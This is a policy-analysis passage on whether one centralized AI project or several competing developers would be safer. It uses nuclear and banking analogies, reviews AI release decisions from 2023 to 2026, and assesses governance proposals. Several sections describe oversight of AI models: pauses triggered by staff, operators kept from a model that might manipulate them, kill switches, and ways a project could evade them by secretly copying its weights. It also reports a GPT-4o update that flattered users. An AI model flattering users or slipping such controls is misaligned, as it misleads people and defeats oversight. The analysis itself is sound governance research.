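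*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared how safety changed at reactors that utilities sold with how it changed at those they kept. This method, difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all reactors. If unplanned shutdowns fell from 10 to 6 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be one fewer shutdown, because the sold reactors would probably have had three fewer anyway.

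At the sold reactors, unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell relative to the other reactors. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019), citing earlier research, reports that the sold reactors also produced about 10% more electricity. Hausman attributes both improvements to the cost of outages. If a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and sells them at $40 each, a 30-day shutdown costs its owner about $29 million in revenue. A utility could recover much of that loss through its regulated prices.

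The safety gains may not be real, however. Serious events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* identifies problems with the data and methods in this research. After corrections, the estimated effect on emergency shutdowns was much smaller, and it was not statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. The most cautious conclusion is that the sales did not noticeably harm safety. Even this conclusion covers only minor events, because no one can directly measure whether the risk of a meltdown changed.

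Hausman's explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep a damaged reactor running to avoid losing revenue. The incentive to operate safely also weakens when a plant is about to close permanently, since its owner has little future income to protect. Owners' limited liability for a catastrophe is another reason for regulation.

A private AI monopoly might respond as the new owners did if a regulator could suspend its model after an accident. A state project with a guaranteed budget would be more like the old utilities. But the sales changed who owned the reactors and how they earned money. They did not combine all the owners into one or break up a single owner. Reactor owners also benefit from running their plants steadily for decades, whereas an AI developer may earn more by replacing its model every few months.

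A national monopoly runs France's nuclear reactors. In the early 1990s, they were more reliable than American ones, and researchers attributed this to standard designs and a single operator that could pass lessons from one plant to another. But from 2009 to 2018, French reactors were available 73% of the time and American ones 92%, according to Benson. Reliability is not a direct measure of safety, since a reactor may be unavailable because its operator has stopped it for a careful inspection.

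Safety is harder to compare because the measures depend on what operators report. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?*, studied more than 19,000 safety events that the French operator reported between 1997 and 2015. Plant managers can fail to notice or report an event, so a plant with many reports might just have more honest managers. Bizet and colleagues therefore used only types of event that they were confident managers always detected and declared. Similarly, a fall in an AI project's reported incidents could mean safer models or less reporting.

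### Why bank monopolies can be cautious or reckless

The longest-running debate about whether market power makes companies more careful is about banks. In many countries, deposit insurance pays customers if their bank fails, so they have little reason to check how it invests. The bank keeps the gains from a risky investment that succeeds, while the insurer covers much of the loss from one that fails.

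A bank that fails loses its charter value, the future profit it could earn by staying in business. Suppose a safe investment earns a bank $5 million, while a gamble has an 80% chance of earning $15 million and a 20% chance of bankrupting it. Before counting the charter, the gamble earns $12 million on average, $7 million more than the safe investment. If the charter is worth $50 million, a 20% chance of losing it costs the bank an average of $10 million, so the bank chooses the safe investment. If new competitors reduce the charter's value to $20 million, the expected loss is only $4 million, so the bank gambles.

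Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that American banks ran into serious trouble in the 1980s, after deposit insurance had seemed to work well for about 50 years, because growing competition had lowered their charter values. He argued that the banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital to absorb losses. Keeley tested the idea with data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, according to the 1988 working paper.

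*The theory of bank risk taking and competition revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) reviewed the later evidence and called it "mixed". It also pointed out that a bank's borrowers make risky choices too. A bank with market power can charge them more interest, which may push them to take greater risks.

Suppose a business borrows $100,000 and can choose between two projects. The safe one returns $120,000 for certain. The risky one has an even chance of returning $130,000 or nothing, and if it returns nothing, the business defaults. At 5% interest, the business expects to keep $15,000 from the safe project and $12,500 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one. At 15%, it expects to keep $5,000 from the safe project and $7,500 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one. The bank's higher rate has made the business more likely to default.

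Determining which effect is stronger requires data. Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006) argue in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that earlier results conflicted partly because studies had measured either risk or competition well, but not both. They built one model of each effect and tested the predictions on two samples, about 2,500 US banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 less industrialized countries. In both, banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. This contradicts the charter value theory, but it does not prove that concentration caused the risk.

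An AI monopoly could face both effects. Its future profits would give it a reason to be careful, as a valuable charter does for a bank. But if it charged high prices to the companies that adapt its models, those companies might have less to lose from an accident and cut back on their own testing. The first effect would probably be weak in a state project, but the second could occur under private or state ownership.

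The comparison with banks is least useful for catastrophes. When a bank fails, the government can close it and repay its depositors, and regulators can often see its losses growing beforehand. Taxpayers may bear much of the cost, but they can recover. No insurer could compensate the public for an AI disaster that killed most people, and the project's accounts might look excellent until it happened.

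## What AI companies' release decisions from 2023 to 2026 show

AI companies' many release decisions are more direct evidence than the analogies to banks and reactors. If the race models are right, companies should spend less time on safety work when competition is close and more when they have a lead. Their decisions support the first prediction better than the second. None of this evidence comes from a monopoly. Even in 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead, Google and Anthropic were working to catch up with OpenAI.

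### Testing times at OpenAI

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety work. Microsoft, its main investor, put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before OpenAI's release, while trying to win users from Google.

GPT-4o got much less testing time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened the day after GPT-4o came out. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

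In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to test its models, down from months. Some had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI released later that month. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Companies also release models more often now, so they can test each one less without testing less overall. A company that tests one model a year for 24 weeks does as much testing as a company that tests eight models for three weeks each. But the second company would miss any flaw that takes eight weeks to find, and one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

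No catastrophe followed either launch. That is only weak evidence that the testing was adequate, because a release with a 1% chance of disaster would also go well 99 times out of 100. OpenAI had a smaller failure in late April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o and the model began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off, but users in a trial seemed to like the new version, so the company released it, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI had given its customers something they liked at the expense of quality, as the New York garages did when they passed dirty cars.

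OpenAI has also delayed a release while facing competition. According to Somatirtha in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*, the company postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish in order to run more safety tests. This July 2025 postponement was the model's second delay. The model came out about three weeks later than planned. Because OpenAI could not recall the weights once it published them, it had more reason to wait than it has with a paid service.

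The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on the whole industry, warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. But it also found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Competition did not stop those companies from guarding against a danger they took seriously.

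### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Several companies' safety policies account for competition. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it handles severe risks, to allow it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

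Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 60%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 70% and still have the safer model. The change might add little risk at first, since most attackers would use the rival's model. But if the rival improved its safeguards to stop 95%, OpenAI's model would become the easier one to misuse until OpenAI strengthened its safeguards again.

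A single project could use this clause to excuse weaker safeguards only if a foreign developer released a dangerous model. It would also have no domestic rival whose safeguards it had to exceed.

Google DeepMind's framework warns that the company's precautions may protect society only if other developers take similar ones. These clauses show that companies expect competition to affect their safety decisions, but they don't show how often it has done so.

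### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model's weights is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

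Anthropic's stated reason closely matches the race models. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The change is therefore evidence of how the company expected competition to affect it, not evidence that competition had already prevented a pause.

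Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons for its new policy, and both would also apply to a sole developer. The first was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The second was a finding by the research organization RAND that the highest level of security is not yet possible and will probably need government help.

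Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, that the old policy had also created a perverse incentive. If Anthropic declared that a model had passed a threshold, it would have to add expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave it a reason not to make the declaration. A company without rivals would lose less by pausing, but it would still have to pay for the safeguards.

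How much protection the change removed is debatable, because the 2023 policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. In 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had therefore doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They came to think it was better for the company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a commitment it would not honor, but they still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies.

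Others were harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. Semafor reported that one executive defended the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This explanation is more believable because Anthropic damaged its reputation by admitting that competitors might lead it to release riskier models, though blaming them is also convenient for a company that wants more freedom.

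### What Anthropic promises to do with a lead

The new policy includes a promise that applies only when Anthropic is ahead, meaning that it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. In that case, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

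If Anthropic became the only frontier developer, it would have to meet its strictest standard, because it could not cite a competitor as a reason to relax it. In theory, this supports the case for centralization.

In practice, the promise covers few situations. Under the policy, a highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that helps double the pace of AI progress. Top-ranked models typically keep first place for about seven weeks, so Anthropic would also find it hard to show that nobody else was close. The company judges for itself whether it has a lead, and its board can change the policy.

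Anthropic makes a similar promise for the opposite situation, in which every competitor with a highly capable model can show that the model's risks are contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good. Under this policy, a company with careful rivals might therefore be as cautious as one with no rivals.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a chance to use a lead in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to its partners in Project Glasswing and only for cybersecurity. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them.

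| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and its limited release |
| Late April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which is nearly as good at hacking |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to its partners |
| June 22 | OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scores above Mythos 5 on a hacking test |
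| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 stays with vetted partners |

The public waited nine weeks after the announcement for a model of similar ability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the version without those safeguards was still unavailable to the public in September.

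Anthropic was far quicker to use the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems, after which staff began using an early version widely. The company was more cautious than usual, since it had never held such a review before internal use, but employees still had the model six weeks before the announcement and 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5. This fits the earlier prediction that a leader would be patient mainly about sales.

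Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to withhold the model. Hacking is not one of the policy's formal risk categories, and Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks the policy does cover remained low. The decision was therefore up to the company's leaders. The director of a single project could make the same choice, or could release the model without breaking any rule.

Outsiders can study this case only because Anthropic published a system card for a model it was not selling, which it had never done before. Most unreleased models have no such document. Companies may have delayed or abandoned other models because they were dangerous, or used dangerous ones internally, without telling anyone.

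### Danger, computing capacity or a lead

Anthropic says it limited the model's release because the model was dangerous. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, agrees and argues that a general release would have given attackers ways into almost all the world's software. Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, also found the risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time. Anthropic's choice of partners fits this account. When it later expanded the program, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

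The restricted launch of Mythos Preview also has a commercial explanation. *Release tension*, an article on the launch, points out that Anthropic was already limiting how much customers could use Claude. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as the company's best public model, which suggests that it needed a lot of computing power. A limited release would let Anthropic wait to add customers until it had enough computing power to serve them. It could also give Anthropic power over companies that build products with its models.

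Anthropic was still short of capacity in June. When it launched Fable 5, it included the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until it had more capacity. But limited capacity cannot explain why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to partners, because the two are the same model at the same price and differ mainly in their safeguards. Danger therefore best explains whom Anthropic excluded, though limited capacity may have affected how long they waited.

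Mythos's abilities were real. The surge in serious vulnerabilities that organizations disclosed in June 2026 would be hard to explain if Anthropic had invented the danger. Some observers suspect that the warning about Mythos was marketing, since a model that is too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to that view and points out that Fable came out only two months after the warning.

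The evidence that Anthropic waited because it had a lead is weaker. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Tests suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). If Anthropic had been willing to wait only while it was well ahead, it would probably have released its own model soon afterwards, but it waited over six more weeks. A lead may still have made the original decision easier, and so may the income from Claude Opus, which the company kept selling.

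Competition may have hurried the June release of Fable 5, although Anthropic was able to release it sooner partly by accepting safeguards that made it less useful. The company wrote that it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards were too broad. They blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for almost any request, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible and that it could aim to make jailbreaks slow and expensive.

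### OpenAI's restricted releases

OpenAI handled similar abilities differently. It released the standard GPT-5.5 to the public and offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, only to vetted security professionals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. By June, both companies had a public model with safeguards and a less restricted one for approved users. OpenAI reached that arrangement about a month earlier, without a clear lead and without first withholding its main model for nine weeks.

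The release of GPT-5.6 is a closer match to the Mythos delay. OpenAI initially offered the model only to customers cleared by the US government, Roytburg and Nolan reported on June 26 in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, then did additional tests, and OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9. OpenAI said this process was not how it preferred to release models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

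A government request caused this delay, not a lead over competitors or the company's own policy. The US order to keep Anthropic's models away from foreign nationals, which came three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had a similar effect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone until July 1 because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. In both cases, a government slowed a release while the companies remained competitors. Neither case shows whether the government would have been as strict with a model of its own.

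### Amodei's call to slow the frontier

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

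The main obstacle to slowing down is that rivals may overtake a company that does. Around the time of Anthropic's policy change, Amodei and Hassabis both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Merging the American companies would remove the competition among them but not the pressure to stay ahead of China.

Amodei's position is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment, but it also suits the company's interests. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits, since a limit on progress might make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Such a limit could also make AI safer, so a leading company's support for it doesn't show whether the company cares more about safety or profit.

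A company that supports a joint slowdown also gives up little until the slowdown begins. Altman backed the idea, and he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later proposed limits of their own in the same autumn that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The race models predict this combination of support for limits and continued releases.

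## Rules meant to keep one project, or several, cautious

AI company leaders can call for limits while still releasing models because no limit yet binds all of them. Rules for competing developers therefore try to reduce the rewards for rushing or to slow everyone down together. A single project needs different rules. It doesn't have to stay ahead of a domestic rival, but it also has no such rival to expose its mistakes, so most proposals try to give someone the power to stop it.

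### A board that can refuse permission

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for an American government project, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. The most powerful is a board, created by Congress, whose decisions would bind the director. The project would need the board's approval to train a model at a new level of computing power or to use a new model for its own research.

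The members would be civilians who understand catastrophic AI risks. The president would appoint them and the Senate would confirm them, as with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That board can only make recommendations, but this one would have veto power.

The board would vote before pre-training, before the later stages of training, before internal use, and before the model got access to more systems or data. Each time, technical staff would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The burden of proof would fall on the people who wanted to continue, unlike at NASA, where engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

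Continuing past a checkpoint would take a supermajority. Suppose the board has five members, and each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. A simple majority would approve it about 3% of the time, while a rule requiring four votes would cut that to 0.3%. But if each member also had a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, the four-vote rule would block 18% of safe models, compared with 3% under a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends simple majorities for decisions that are easy to reverse.

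The members' errors might not be independent, because they would all rely on evidence from the same project. Most people with the right skills might also already work for that project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

A director would still want an early launch but would have to persuade the board to allow it. This requirement rewards good evidence, but also good salesmanship. A president could weaken the board by appointing allies or leaving seats empty, and Congress could repeal the law.

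Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A board that followed its own rules might therefore face its hardest decision early, when it had to stop the project while a foreign rival was catching up.

### Pauses that junior staff can start

Under the pause protocols, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague, who would stop it without asking anyone else. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever requested the pause would then have about an hour to justify it to the project's safety monitors. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause, and the board would make the final decision.

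Toyota has a similar rule that lets anyone on its production lines stop work. The rule makes it less risky for a junior employee to act on a suspicion. Under such a rule, the OpenAI staff who let a test continue in June 2026 could have stopped it first and looked for reasons afterwards.

False alarms need not delay training much. If 2,000 people could stop training and each did so needlessly once every five years, the project would have 400 false alarms a year. At an hour each, they would take up about 5% of its training time. Sabotage is a more serious worry, since a spy could use the same power to slow the project down. Hastings-Woodhouse considers allowing staff only to request a pause, but a request might take too long if a model were about to escape.

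The president could also order an immediate halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. The data centers would have no connection to outside networks, so the order would go through the same designated employee.

A single project could set one list of dangerous capabilities that require a pause, without having to compete with a domestic rival that had a shorter list. But managers could make the list useless without changing it. For example, if the first engineer to stop a training run lost a promotion because of it, few others would try.

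### Dissent that has to end in a decision

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel that has to resolve the dispute. Some government agencies let employees record their disagreement with a policy and then do nothing about it. The model for the channel is a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. Ideally, the panel members have relevant expertise and do not manage the employee. The employee could appeal their decision.

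A surrogate could argue the case so that the employee remained anonymous. This might not protect employees well in a small team, because managers could guess which of three engineers had seen a particular test result. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints, also says nobody has tested whether existing legal protections cover dissent channels. Congress could settle the question by adding these channels to the law.

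Staff would also have to report to the board and the project's auditors regularly, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence messages. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

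These channels help warnings reach leaders and make sending them less risky, but they don't make leaders want to hear them. Their effectiveness therefore depends heavily on the board's independence.

### Separating the people who build from the people who judge

The other four features mostly prevent people who want to move fast from providing the justification for it. At each checkpoint, a team with no role in managing the project would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and a special inspector general could audit the safety work.

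A separate intelligence office would track China's progress, because the project's own builders might exaggerate it to justify moving faster. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed incautious work on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. The office would also plan for an American pause, including how to tell China about it and, ideally, provide evidence of the dangerous capabilities that prompted it.

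One of the Energy Department's laboratories would develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement, such as chips that block prohibited computations. Its staff would need less secrecy than the project's and could work with other countries. These methods would make a long pause more practical by giving the United States some way to check that its rivals had stopped too.

Finally, the board would limit how much the project's own models could speed up its research. If AI made development 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the results. A limit would reduce the reward for using a new model internally before anyone understood it, but would be hard to enforce without a good measure of the speedup.

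### A project that only trains and tests models

Tom Davidson would limit a single project's power by having it only pre-train models and test them for catastrophic risks, while more than five private companies adapted the models and sold access. Forethought also raises the possibility of restricting a project's right to make money, lobby politicians or invest in the media.

The project's leaders would then gain little commercially from an early launch. The companies would compete to build better products, but none could race to train a larger model. The companies would have engineers who knew the models well and customers who complained about flaws, so this design would preserve more expertise outside the project than an ordinary monopoly would.

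The companies would still depend on the project for their next model. A company that published an embarrassing flaw might fear losing access, unless a regulator guaranteed every company equal access. Companies might also weaken safeguards to attract customers, as New York's garages passed dirty cars. The project's safety tests might not show how a model behaves after a company adapts it.

Internal use is a larger gap, because the project would still adapt models for its own safety testing and AI research. It could use its best model, before any company had seen it, to build the next one. The project would also still have foreign rivals. If the government grew tired of funding the project, it could let the project sell directly to customers, and the companies would then be competing with their only supplier.

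### Selling any model the project uses

Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they do. Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this.

If there were only one project, the sale rule would prevent its leaders from keeping the best model for themselves. Customers could test the model and use it to defend themselves, and legislators would at least know that it existed.

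The rule could also encourage the project to sell models before they are safe. Suppose a new model would add $1 billion a month to the value of the project's research but needs four more months of work on safeguards before it is safe to sell. Without the rule, staff could use it during those months while customers waited. Under the rule, staff would have to wait too, which would cost the project $4 billion and give its managers a strong reason to declare the safeguards finished early.

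A strict sale rule would have required Anthropic either to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, despite the model's skill at hacking, or to stop using it. A looser rule might let a company sell a version with safeguards, but the company could then make that version so weak or expensive that the rule achieved little.

Like a policy of keeping several companies at the same level, the sale rule could leave each company less time for safety work if rivals learned from the models they bought. China could also buy the models and learn from them, unless the government restricted foreign sales.

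### An international monopoly

None of these designs removes foreign competition. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes one that might. Its structure is based on that of Intelsat, which many countries set up to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

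Members would ban training runs above 10^27 computing operations unless the project approved them. Non-member countries that obeyed the same limit would receive part of the profits, while those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. This would make racing less attractive. The project could slow down when AI became dangerous, and MacAskill thinks even pauses of a few months could be very valuable.

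The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Deploying a model or publishing its weights would need two thirds of the votes. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so they and the United States would together have 67%, just enough to approve either step.

That protection has a loophole. Companies could buy shares from the 23% on offer to later investors, but would get no votes. If they bought all 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could approve a deployment alone. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a rule that would close the loophole, which is that two thirds of the founding members must also agree, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

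The founders would also have physical means of enforcement. Each would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of all nine would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. MacAskill accepts that the United States might refuse this, and suggests that each founder could instead destroy only its own chips. That would be a much weaker threat. If the other founders owned half the chips and destroyed them all, Gan's formula implies that the United States could still advance about 71% as fast as before, provided it had the complete weights.

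MacAskill tentatively favored an international project but has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve the problem of controlling AI. The project also depends on the United States staying in it and on nobody training a frontier model in secret.

### Whether a powerful project would obey

Hadshar and Davidson object that such checks depend on policy rather than on the need to survive competition, and their objection applies to every design for a single project. They have seen no plan that comes close to stopping a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

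The seven safety features are the most vulnerable, because nearly everyone who would enforce them works for the same government. A project that had just given the president a large military advantage would be well placed to ask Congress for an exemption, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did for its dam. Davidson's companies would have their own money and political influence, but they could not replace the project's models if it cut them off. Cotra's outside verifier would be useless once the project refused it access.

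MacAskill's switches are a better answer because foreign leaders could use them without the project's consent. But they would work only while every copy of the model was in data centers the switches controlled. A project that had secretly copied its model elsewhere, or disabled the switches, could still ignore its partners.

Rules for several companies also depend on politics, and competition can disappear if one developer gets far enough ahead. But losing the rules would have different effects in the two cases. If Congress repealed a safety law that covered five companies, they would start racing again, but they could still test each other's models and hire each other's dissatisfied staff. If Congress abolished a single project's board, there might be no race at home, but nobody outside the project would have both the skill and the motive to expose its mistakes. The objection is therefore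 more serious for hidden flaws and abuses of power than for speed.

### A limit on speed for every developer

In Gan's model, a common rule could slow several developers without merging them. The rule that maximizes the developers' joint profits would cut the share of computing power spent on making models more capable from 50% to 0.06%. Safety research would keep its 5%, and nearly all the rest would go to serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls as low as 6% because so little capability research remains.

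Governments might prefer a milder rule. A limit of 10% would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 52%, and a limit of 5% would lower it to 40%. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than a year, perhaps because of a foreign rival, the best limit would be 7.7%, with a 47% chance of catastrophe. The 47% leaves out any danger from the rival's own AI.

A rule like this would need strong enforcement, because each developer would gain by breaking it. Under Gan's assumptions, a developer that secretly moved one month ahead of two rivals that obeyed the rule would gain 0.25% of its stake from earning its profits sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. It would lose about 0.1% from the added hazard. For a company with a stake of $300 billion, the net gain would be about $8 billion. If regulators caught half of all violations, the fine would have to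 exceed $16 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The European Union's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of yearly sales in most cases, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. The power to stop a training run would probably deter cheating better than such a fine.

Regulators would also have to see how developers use their chips. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its computing power, among other figures, and says it plans to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. These steps are voluntary, but they would provide much of the information a regulator needed. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei used a second essay on pacing to propose legislation that would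 include such evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back can look like a cartel. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A government that set the limit itself would avoid some of this difficulty, but it could repeal the limit if a foreign rival began to catch up.

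### Restraint by one company, and publishing everything

Voluntary restraint would be much simpler than a common rule, but in Gan's model, one developer that slows to the rule's pace alone achieves only 27% of the rule's reduction in risk. Smaller sacrifices are about as ineffective, since a limit of 10% adopted by one developer would lower the risk only from 75% to 68%.

Gan also considers requiring every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, which would remove the race without setting any limit. A discovery by one company would advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead by working faster. Each company's research would also move the whole industry into danger. In the model, each company would weigh all of that danger against the benefit of arriving sooner, and the developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

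Requiring companies to publish their discoveries works only if they publish everything immediately. A company that could keep a discovery to itself for three months would have a three-month lead worth racing for. An enforcer would have to know what the company had discovered to know what it had failed to publish.

Foreign rivals could also read the findings, and Gan's model leaves out how they would use them. If China gets most of its progress from copying, publishing the findings openly could eliminate the American lead that makes a pause possible. Restricting them to American developers would help only if nothing leaked.

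### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The American government has so far chosen voluntary safety controls. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to these in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

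| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is keeping its commitments |

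The auditors have no deadline, and the companies face no penalty for missing these dates. The companies still have some reason to comply, because one that openly broke a promise to the president could lose government contracts or invite stricter rules.

Gan finds that under the Accord, a developer that passes its audit still gains as much as before by arriving first, so in the model the race continues at the same pace. The audits could reduce risk by making companies do more safety work, but faster development would offset part of the benefit. If every developer raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, each would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety research and a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4%.

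The Accord's main purpose is to have auditors find flaws, but the model does not measure how well they do this. Recent experience also suggests that access alone won't make auditors' findings public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

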